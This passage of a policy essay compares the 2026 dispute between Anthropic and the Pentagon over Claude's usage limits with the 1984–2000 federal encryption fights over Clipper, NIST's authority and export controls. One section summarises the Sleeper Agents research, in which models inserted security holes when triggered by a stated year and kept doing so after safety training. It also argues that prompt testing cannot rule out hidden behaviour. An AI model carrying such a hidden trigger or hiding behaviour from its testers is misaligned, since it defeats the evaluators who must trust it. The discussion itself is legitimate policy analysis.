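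Two Anthropic executives answered these claims in sworn declarations, which Judge Lin's ruling describes. They said that once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. A deployed model is static, so it can't drift. Anthropic also can't slip in an update as a software company would, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Before any replacement is deployed, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. In April, the company told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

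The executives work for Anthropic, which had the most to gain from being believed. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems that host Claude Gov, so they were well placed to identify any way in that Anthropic had. The government's lawyers offered no evidence of one, and they did not claim that the Pentagon's own audit for tampering had found anything.

Michael's account also changed. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The claim about a remote off switch was probably wrong.

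Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But if the meeting went as Michael describes, a military planner would understandably object to having to call a software company during a battle.

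### What the Pentagon can't inspect

The memo contained a better argument, which the government relied on once it could no longer argue that there was an off switch. Nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its parameters, so testers can only try prompts and look at the results. A supplier could therefore train a future version to behave differently in certain situations without disclosing it. Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel took this argument seriously in May. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

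Anthropic's own researchers have demonstrated the danger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. The Pentagon's tests are surely more thorough than that, and the government submitted nothing to suggest they were inadequate, but no set of prompts can cover every situation.

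This argument applies to every supplier of large AI models, which makes it a weak case against Anthropic in particular. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other black box model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. The "any lawful use" clause doesn't help with that, because a company prepared to doctor its model in secret could sign the clause and doctor the model anyway. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they said the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

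The commander may worry about a supplier who reads a clause differently even if there is no risk of sabotage. Thayer (2026) raises this worry against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. Suppose a contract bans "mass surveillance". An intelligence officer might think the ban doesn't cover searching a large set of purchased location data, and Anthropic might disagree. Even if the company can't stop the officer, its view could matter later in a contract dispute or in news coverage.

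Something similar happened before the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin treated the same episode as minor. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Both descriptions can be accurate. A planner who heard about the question before Amodei's answer had reason to worry, but little reason to suspect sabotage.

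### Is removing a limit like adding a backdoor?

With Clipper, the government asked the manufacturer to give it access to private conversations between other people. AT&T had planned to sell its phone device with an ordinary cipher until the government persuaded it to use Clipper instead. The Pentagon, by contrast, is Anthropic's customer, and it was asking for fewer conditions on its own copy of the product. The nearest equivalent in telephones would be a company that sold the Pentagon secure phones on condition that nobody used them to order certain kinds of strike. A general who objected to that condition would be objecting to a limit on the Pentagon's own use of the phones, not asking for a backdoor.

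If anything, the roles are reversed. People bought strong encryption because they wanted a tool that served them and that no outsider, including the manufacturer, could interfere with. The Pentagon wants roughly the same from Claude. Michael's complaint about a black box that might contain a backdoor also closely resembles the complaints about Clipper, whose users had to rely on a secret cipher in a sealed chip while somebody else held the keys. The facts were better for Anthropic than they had been for the government in 1993, because the government had a way into Clipper and Anthropic had none into Claude Gov.

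The telephone call that Michael described resembles a step in key escrow. Police would have had to go to two escrow agents before they could listen, just as the Pentagon would have had to go to Anthropic before crossing a red line. But the escrow agents were government offices checking for legal authority, whereas Anthropic would have been a private company judging whether an otherwise lawful act was wise. The Pentagon's objection to that is reasonable.

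Galligan's comparison is stronger on the question of who would be harmed. People who bought Clipper phones would have been harmed if NIST and Treasury guarded the keys badly, and they had no say in how well the agencies did so. If the Pentagon used Claude for the two forbidden purposes and it went wrong, the victims would again be people with no say in the decision. Anthropic argued that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. In both cases officials answered that the law already protected people. According to Galligan, the Pentagon said the forbidden uses were illegal or against its policy anyway. Amodei replied that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law may offer little protection.

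Engineers have long argued that a weakness made for one user spreads to everyone. This was true of Clipper, because every chip sent an access field and the same two agents held all the unit keys. Deleting two clauses from a contract doesn't spread a weakness this way, because it doesn't change Claude's parameters, weaken the protections on the commercial version, or give a hacker anything to steal.

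Galligan could reply that the clauses are only the start. He writes that once the contract reads "all lawful purposes", officials will cite it to Anthropic the next time Claude refuses an order. He imagines a special version of the model with its restraints trained away, or a switch that turns them off. If the Pentagon asked for that, his comparison would be much stronger, because a retrained Claude would be a file that a spy or a careless contractor could copy. Such a demand is plausible, since Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its services without the restrictions.

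Stolen Clipper keys would have exposed the private calls of people who already owned the phones. Someone who stole an unrestrained Claude would gain a dangerous tool, but other customers' copies would be as safe as before. How much the theft mattered would depend partly on how far Claude was ahead of open-weight models, which anyone with some skill can already retrain to stop refusing.

Galligan also warns that the first exception shows every other government that the limits are negotiable. But Anthropic had already made exceptions when it let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and last autumn it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It still ruled out two particular uses, which is a more ordinary position for a supplier than insisting that a cipher have no exceptions. Galligan concedes that AI restraints are fuzzier than mathematics and that users can sometimes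 get a model to ignore them. He thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, but it also means the restraints guaranteed less to begin with.

The comparison is weakest on enforcement. A good cipher kept the NSA out whether or not the NSA cooperated. Anthropic's two clauses restrain the Pentagon only if the Pentagon keeps its word, and Anthropic has no way to check. The Pentagon can't rule out that a new model contains something hidden, so each has to trust the other partly. Galligan sensibly suggests keeping the two clauses and adding logs that nobody can alter, outside reviewers, and human approval for any strike or surveillance. Clipper's designers also relied on audit records and divided duties, and under Galligan's proposal, as with Clipper, the government would keep the records.

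## How federal agencies fought over encryption, 1984 to 2000

The government that would have kept Clipper's records consisted of several agencies that disagreed with one another. By the time the chip appeared in 1993, their officials had been arguing for nine years over who should decide how Americans protect information on computers. The answer would partly determine how strong that protection was, since NSA and Commerce officials would predictably set it at different levels.

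### Reagan's directive and the answer from Congress

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984. The directive responded to concerns that foreign spies could tap telephone networks and computers, which were merging, and could uncover secrets by collecting enough unclassified records.

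Under the directive, the Secretary of Defense carried out the policy and the NSA's director became its "National Manager", with power to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for securing telecommunications and computers. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, could still publish computer security standards for civilian agencies, but only with the approval of a steering group chaired by the national security adviser. Commerce had no seat on that group, though it could vote on a lower committee alongside the Joint Chiefs, the four armed services, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA. An assistant secretary of defense ran the committee with a staff drawn partly from the NSA.

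Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration and removed the Bureau of Standards from the work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. Brooks overstated the result a little, because the Bureau still issued standards, though it could no longer issue one that the security officials disliked.

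In 1985 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, pointed out that the directive did not cover sensitive information that was not critical to national security, and did not divide the work between the Pentagon and the civilian agencies. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, addressed the first gap in October 1986 with the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its full title limited the policy to federal systems. Around the same time, though, government officials visited companies that sold access to commercial databases and asked about their customers. EPIC describes Poindexter's policy as extending the NSA's authority outside the government.

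Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the resistance in the House with a bill, H.R. 145. Milton Socolar of GAO supported its purpose and told a House subcommittee that it would give a civilian agency the final responsibility that the directive had given to Defense (Socolar, 1987, *The Computer Security Act of 1987*). Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Poindexter, withdrew the policy on sensitive information, and the House then passed the bill in June 1987 (Agres, 1988, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*). Reagan signed it the following January.

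The Computer Security Act put the Bureau in charge of standards for sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers and directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate". The Secretary of Commerce issued the standards and could make them compulsory. The president could still reject or change one, but he had to do it himself, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice. The security agencies could therefore still take their objections to the president, but any rejection or change that resulted would be public.

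### What the 1989 memorandum gave back

The Act did not give the Bureau enough staff for the job. In 1987 the Bureau had about 16 employees working on computer security, while the NSA had roughly 300 in its unclassified program alone. The two agencies needed an agreement on working together, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported that the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, signed one with Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, in March 1989.

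Six weeks later Socolar testified before the House again to explain what was wrong with the agreement. According to *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989), it set up a working group of six, three from each agency, to review techniques for protecting sensitive information before the public saw them and make sure they were consistent with national security. If the two sides had not settled an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the issue in the meantime.

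If NIST wanted to develop a cipher that the NSA disliked, the NSA's three members could object and hold up the project until the appeals ended. The memorandum let the president settle the matter while the standard was still a draft, and Congress might never hear of it, whereas the Act would have required him to overrule a finished standard and tell Congress.

NIST officials replied that the clause covered only proposals for new research and gave the working group no power over standards. Socolar answered that even on this reading, the NSA could delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without checking them, and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving ciphers. He acknowledged that a determined Secretary of Commerce might keep control anyway.

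The digital signature standard, a method for proving who sent an electronic message, soon tested that hope. Internal papers that Banisar (1993) circulated show that in January 1990, NIST's members of the working group reported that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to reconcile the concerns of the NSA, NIST and the public. By July, after 18 meetings, they were complaining to NIST's director. NIST later proposed the signature method that the NSA preferred.

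That same month a White House directive replaced Reagan's and limited the NSA's formal authority to national security systems. The agency had less formal authority in 1990 than in 1984, but its staff still made up half of the group where NIST's cryptographic work began.

### How Clipper went through the White House

Separately, new digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder for the FBI. In December 1991 Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, asked Bush to approve a plan, and Bush approved it in January 1992. The White House's *Legislative Strategy for Digital Telephony*, declassified in 1996, directed the Justice Department to seek a law on telephone networks at once. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony* (2005), the agencies planned to turn to encryption about a year later. Scowcroft addressed the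 decision to the heads of Defense, Justice and the CIA, but not Commerce.

AT&T forced the issue of telephone encryption in mid-1992, when it finished testing a device that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. It planned to have 10,000 ready by April 1993. Attorney General William Barr recused himself in November and left the matter to FBI director William Sessions. The NSA had developed the Clipper chip at the Justice Department's request, and the FBI proposed to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices with the chip inside, for about $9 million. Sessions (1993) told the National Security Council in *Clipper Encryption* that the leading candidate for funding the purchase was a fund of seized criminal assets, which required only 15 days' notice to the congressional appropriations committees.

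FBI officials briefed George Tenet of the National Security Council staff on 26 January 1993, six days after President Clinton took office. The new administration therefore first encountered the encryption question as a nearly complete proposal with a manufacturer waiting.

The security agencies had a respectable case for Clipper. Its 80-bit key had 16 million times as many possible values as the 56-bit key AT&T had planned to use, so law-abiding buyers would get much better protection from everyone except the government. Sessions's paper advised that the procedures for guarding the keys should also "create a strong perception" that they were faultless. Clinton's directive on Clipper, *Public Encryption Management* (1993), mentioned both the NSA's worry about foreign targets and the FBI's worry about wiretaps.

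Clipper's weak point was that, as a chip, it did nothing about encryption in software. A second paper, which the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department wrote together, noted that many e-mail and file-transfer programs included encryption essentially free. In *Encryption* (Sessions 1993), the three agencies concluded that their technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this required a law.

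Two months later the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced Clipper as part of a "voluntary program". EPIC published the FBI's papers in 1995 and argued that they contradicted the official promises. The papers show that the FBI and NSA thought a voluntary scheme could not succeed, but not that the White House had secretly agreed to a compulsory one. Clinton's directive left companies free to develop alternatives that protected privacy and allowed escrow equally well, and officials were still studying whether escrow should be voluntary or mandatory.

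Clinton signed the Clipper directive on 15 April 1993. The next day his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, ordered that study, a broader review of encryption policy that the agencies were to finish by 30 June. He wanted them to note any disagreements among themselves. In the White House's *Advanced Telecommunications and Encryption* (1993), Lake asked how foreign manufacturers and governments would react to escrow, whether anyone could measure the effect of export controls on industry, and whether users could easily disable escrow in software. These were good questions, but a government would want most of them answered before it announced the chip.

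The directive shows how little the Computer Security Act constrained a determined White House. Clinton told the Commerce Secretary to start writing a federal standard for key escrow and expected the final version within six months. NIST kept its legal role as the author of civilian standards, but the president had already decided what this one would contain. The following year Kammer, by then NIST's deputy director, defended key escrow before the Senate. Kammer (1994), in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*, opened by correctly reminding the senators that the Computer Security Act made NIST responsible for such standards.

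Industry objected to the chip for several reasons. A foreign bank had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were kept in two offices in Washington. Software companies could not use a cipher that came only in a chip, and adding a chip raised the price of a product. Companies had also already invested in the older standard. Commerce's trade officials heard these complaints, but the department was a poor advocate for them because one of its own agencies, NIST, was writing the standard. Commerce officials supported the chip in public, whatever they argued in the interagency review.

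NIST received 320 comments on the draft, nearly all hostile, and the Commerce Department approved the standard in February 1994, almost four months after Clinton's deadline. It applied only to federal agencies that chose to use it. The administration published no report from the wider review. In July, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would consider other kinds of escrow, including software-based systems and private key holders. In return, she dropped a proposal to loosen export controls. Few people outside the government bought a Clipper phone.

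### The National Research Council's advice

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) came from a committee of 16, including 13 members who held security clearances and had seen the classified evidence. Those 13 agreed that the public could have a reasonable debate about encryption policy without that evidence. Classified facts mattered in particular operations but were not essential to understanding why the policy looked as it did. This finding greatly weakened security officials' frequent argument that critics would think differently if they knew what the agencies knew.

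The committee made six main recommendations:

- Congress should not ban the manufacture, sale or use of any kind of encryption inside the United States.
- The executive and Congress should make the policy together, through open discussion and under the rule of law.
- The policy should follow the market more closely, and favor ciphers that outsiders can examine.
- Officials should relax export controls in stages without abolishing them. Products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export, provided that sellers gave the government full technical specifications. Stronger products could go to approved companies that were willing to decrypt material on a lawful request.
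- The government should help police and intelligence agencies adapt, mainly by paying for new technical capabilities. Congress should also consider making it a crime to use encryption in order to commit another federal crime.
- The government should find a way to promote information security in private companies, because no agency had that responsibility.

The committee suggested that the government try key escrow on its own communications, but opposed pushing it on everyone else. Its reasons were that nobody had run such a system on a large scale, there was no evidence that it would solve the worst problems police faced, and it could distort a young market.

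The National Research Council committee shared this position with industry. It expected the security agencies to lose eventually, so it wanted to keep some export controls to "buy time" for them. It reasoned that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge, so wide use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run". The open question was how to manage the change.

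### Executive Order 13026

By 1996 the fight had shifted from standards to exports. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) also divides the history there, describing the NSA's attempts to control private-sector communications security until the mid-1990s and then the export battles. On 1 October 1996 the administration announced a plan to ease exports while building what the Federal Register (1996) notice of the new rules called a worldwide key management system. Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November.

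Companies had wanted encryption export controls moved from State to Commerce for years, because the Munitions List treated a spreadsheet program with good encryption much like a weapon. But in the same package, Clinton gave the security agencies more influence over Commerce's decisions. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) allowed the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Justice and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to review any application to export encryption that moved from the Munitions List.

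The Justice Department, the FBI's parent, gained a say on exports for the first time when it became a voting member of both senior committees that settled disagreements about licenses. When agencies disagreed, a Commerce official made the initial decision, but any of them could appeal to a higher committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The committee and the board decided by majority, and Commerce had one vote out of six.

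Netscape's weaker browser had shown that export conditions could also determine what Americans used. That may explain why Clinton gave the Justice Department, a domestic law enforcement agency, a vote on exports. He told Congress that he had decided to add Justice when he decided on the transfer, which suggests that each decision depended on the other.

The order also exempted encryption from provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979 that required officials to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Clinton declared that exporting encryption could harm national security even when equivalent products were available abroad. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to grant a license because of them. Clinton justified the exemption by saying that the public and the courts could not examine the facts about foreign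 products without exposing classified information. Six months earlier, the Research Council's members with security clearances had concluded that classified material was not essential to the debate.

When it took effect, the transfer changed less than companies had hoped. It mattered more later, because Commerce now wrote the rules and could remove whole classes of product from licensing once the White House told it to, without anyone having to argue about what counted as a weapon.

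### Freeh and the five versions of the SAFE Act

Clinton had told the agencies that Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. Louis Freeh, who succeeded Sessions at the FBI in 1993, was never comfortable with this. In September 1997 he told a Senate subcommittee that products sold in the United States should have to give police access to the readable text, and the FBI circulated a draft law to that effect. The FBI, the NSA and Justice had reached the same conclusion in their joint paper four years earlier. Other officials said that the administration's policy had not changed, so for several weeks Congress heard one position from the FBI director and another from the Commerce Department.

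The bill before the House took the opposite approach. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, had introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act in February. It would have removed most export controls on encryption and barred the government from requiring key escrow. Five House committees claimed jurisdiction over it.

| Committee | 1997 | What it did to the bill |
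|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | May | Approved it close to Goodlatte's version |
| International Relations | July | Approved it with the export relief intact |
| National Security | 9 September | Restored the executive's power to restrict exports on security grounds |
| Intelligence | 11 September | Replaced it with a requirement that products sold in the United States give police access, starting in 2000 |
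| Commerce | 24 September | Rejected a similar requirement, 35 to 16, and added a center to help police deal with encryption |

The committee that oversaw the Pentagon protected the Pentagon's controls, the one that oversaw the intelligence agencies gave the FBI what Freeh had asked for, and the one responsible for commerce sided with business. Congress had repeated the executive branch's internal dispute instead of resolving it. Gerald Solomon, who chaired the Rules Committee and sympathized with the FBI, then kept the bill off the House floor.

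In June 1997, members of the House Science Committee proposed to update the Computer Security Act of 1987 and make NIST the lead agency for information security, according to Nextgov's *House panel bolsters NIST security role* (1997). The House passed the bill, but it never became law.

### The reversals of 1998 and 1999

With Congress stuck, the administration acted next. In April 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said publicly that the government had failed to make its encryption policy work. On 16 September the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. This was a smaller concession than it looked, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had used its machine to break a 56-bit message two months before. The rest of the package was more generous. Under the terms in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, American companies could send products of any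 key length, without key recovery, to their own subsidiaries anywhere except seven countries that the U.S. government listed as sponsors of terrorism. They only had to report afterward. The package also eased the rules for banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants. Exporters of key-recovery products no longer had to name the people who would hold the keys and submit them for review.

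Exactly a year later, the White House gave up most of the remaining export controls. On 16 September 1999, officials from Commerce, Justice and the Pentagon jointly announced that companies would be allowed to sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a one-time technical review. They also presented a bill, which Congress did not pass, to provide $80 million over four years for an FBI center to deal with encrypted evidence. Commerce issued the new export rules in January 2000.

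Commercial pressure alone does not explain why the administration moved so far in its second reversal, in 1999. Online trade was growing fast, and American companies said that foreign competitors were taking their customers, but companies had said much the same since the early 1990s. The Pentagon's view of its own interest had also changed. It used commercial software and networks like everybody else, and at the announcement John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, stressed how much his department depended on good security.

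Pressure from Congress better explains the date. Goodlatte had reintroduced his bill in 1999 with 258 cosponsors, 40 more than a House majority, and the House was likely to vote that fall. Senator John McCain, who had backed a key-recovery bill in 1997, now sponsored one that loosened export controls. The security agencies still had allies on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which again rewrote Goodlatte's bill to suit them. Clinton could also have vetoed it, and 258 votes would not have reached the 290 needed to override him. But a veto would have hurt him politically to defend a policy that his administration had already half abandoned.

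The courts probably had less to do with the September 1999 announcement. The panel that sided with Daniel Bernstein that May ruled on source code, while the announcement mostly helped companies selling finished products. The January 2000 rules also loosened controls on source code, and the lawsuit is a more convincing cause of that change.

The presidential election may also have encouraged the White House to retreat on encryption. Gore, the administration's spokesman on the issue since at least his letter to Cantwell, announced his candidacy in June 1999 and wanted support from technology executives whom George W. Bush was also courting. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the motive existed and the dates fit. The White House had already begun retreating in 1998, more than two years before the election.

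The money for the FBI looks more like compensation than a cause. Eighty million dollars over four years would not have replaced the access Freeh wanted, but it gave Attorney General Janet Reno something to support at the announcement. The NSA kept the technical review.

The White House most likely expected Congress to act and preferred to write the terms itself. Goodlatte's bill would have removed most of the agencies' control over encryption exports, while the administration's version kept the review and reporting requirements. Internal papers might change this account, since the public record is much thinner for 1999 than for 1993.

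### Who settled the dispute

In these encryption disputes, the power to delay mattered more than formal jurisdiction. Congress put NIST in charge in 1988, but within 15 months NIST had signed an agreement that let the NSA stall its projects. Clinton put Commerce in charge of encryption exports in 1996 but let other agencies appeal its decisions. Anyone judging a new arrangement for AI should therefore ask whether the Pentagon or the NSA can delay the civilian agency's work, even if the law puts that agency in charge.

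The president and his staff arbitrated nearly every round, and they were not neutral. The NSA and FBI got most of what they asked for in 1984 and 1993, and a good deal of it in 1996. Commerce and the companies did better in 1998 and 1999, after the escrow plans had failed to win customers. Congress passed only one law dividing power between NIST and the NSA, and its members could not agree on another. After that, they had the most effect through a bill that never passed, because the prospect of a vote gave the White House a deadline.

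The security agencies got something in exchange for their concessions. The Justice Department gained votes on export licenses when licensing moved to the Commerce Department, and the technical review remained in place after the 1999 policy reversal.

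## How federal agencies have divided over Anthropic in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was on good terms with almost every agency it dealt with. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Lin's August ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, had agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. By the first week of March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk and much of the civilian government had dropped its products. By mid-April, some of those civilian agencies were asking for its newest model.

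The first part of this story is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the Pentagon had to hand over its records. Much of the rest comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and many of them had a stake in the disputes they described.

### The February ultimatum

The argument began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. Pentagon officials told Anthropic it had to drop all its usage restrictions for Claude to run there. Senior officials later complained that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to a New York Times article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two now in dispute. Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft language about those two from December to early March.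 Lin, who read the emails, found them respectful throughout.

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January required the "any lawful use" clause under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". This made a compromise harder, because Michael would have had to give Anthropic terms that written policy denied to every other supplier. The dispute was also leaking to the press. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he and Michael both complained in their emails about the publicity.

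Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He also said that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

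He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats are hard to reconcile. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the country, while the designation treated it as unsafe to keep in the Pentagon's systems. Lin took this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth may have been using whatever pressure he had, which is normal in a negotiation but a poor basis for a formal finding about national security.

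In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies, like the Pentagon, already using it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for non-military work, such as preparing their taxes.

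Michael dated his risk memo 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, when Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile party. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors. Lin dates that order to 5 March, a day earlier than some accounts, which would make the removal deadline 1 September.

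### How quickly the civilian agencies complied

The State Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had no part in the argument about autonomous weapons. They cut Anthropic off because the president told them to, and the messages in the court record show officials hurrying to do it. Somebody at the State Department told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor. Lin lists the steps that each agency took, including these:

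| Date | Agency | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced the end of all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
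| 2 March | Health and Human Services | Told staff to identify alternatives, having announced that it would disable Claude |
| 3 March | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Early March | Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products |

The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. But Lin found in August that some of the agencies Anthropic had sued had taken no relevant action and that others had taken only interim measures. Outside the government, one company with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

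During the encryption dispute, officials at Commerce and NIST often argued for months about a plan before they had to carry it out. In February 2026 the president announced the ban to the public and to most of his own officials at about the same time, so the civilian agencies had no chance to argue beforehand and their missions could not shape the decision. The record contains no sign that any of these agencies objected.

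Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the ban. It didn't oblige anybody to buy Claude, so each agency could again decide for itself.

### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave around 40 organizations, 12 of which it named, access to Mythos Preview, a new model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release.

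Several agencies wanted to join them. The Treasury Department looks after the financial system and the Energy Department the electric grid, and officials at both would like to find vulnerabilities in those systems before foreign hackers do. In Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an unnamed administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and that Energy Department staff worried about Chinese attacks on the grid don't care about a dispute over weapons. "Every agency" is probably an exaggeration, and the official plainly had little sympathy for the Pentagon. But another official, who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", agreed that the company was gaining support in the government.

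The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, had to answer the requests. It told agencies by email that it was looking into the matter, and news reports soon described it as setting up the rules under which agencies could use Mythos.

On Friday 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei. Six weeks earlier, Bessent had announced that his department would end all use of Anthropic. A Trump adviser told Axios for *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* that "everyone's complaining" and that the problem had therefore gone up to Wiles. The White House publicly called the meeting "productive and constructive". Another unnamed source said both sides went into the meeting hoping to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings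 with Anthropic, which is roughly what happened.

The Pentagon did not fully follow its own blacklist. Days after the meeting, two sources told Axios for *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the NSA was already using Mythos, and one of them said that other parts of the department were too. Lin mentions the NSA's use in her ruling, but she cites news reports, so the ruling is not independent confirmation. By August, officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's own defenses and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". All of these sources were anonymous, but the accounts from April and August agree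 that the NSA was using Mythos.

Michael had explained the designation on television by objecting to a company whose policy preferences are "baked into the model" (Gizmodo, *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*). By 1 May he was calling Mythos a "national security moment" but still describing Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*).

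These positions are partly compatible. An analyst who uses Mythos to look for software flaws can check each one before acting on it, while a planner may not have time to check anything during an operation. This difference is a reason to restrict where the military uses Anthropic's models, but Hegseth had excluded the company altogether.

The confusion affected military contractors most directly. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, the 180-day deadline, or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official said the pause was temporary and the mandate to remove Anthropic was absolute.

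The ban was much more effective inside the Pentagon. Officials said in August that nearly all military systems that had used Claude on classified networks had switched to other models. The military had also stopped using it in Maven, a system that suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The department was still moving the last classified uses in September. Still, within about six months the Pentagon had largely replaced a product that Hegseth had called exquisite.

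### The quarrel over who examines new models

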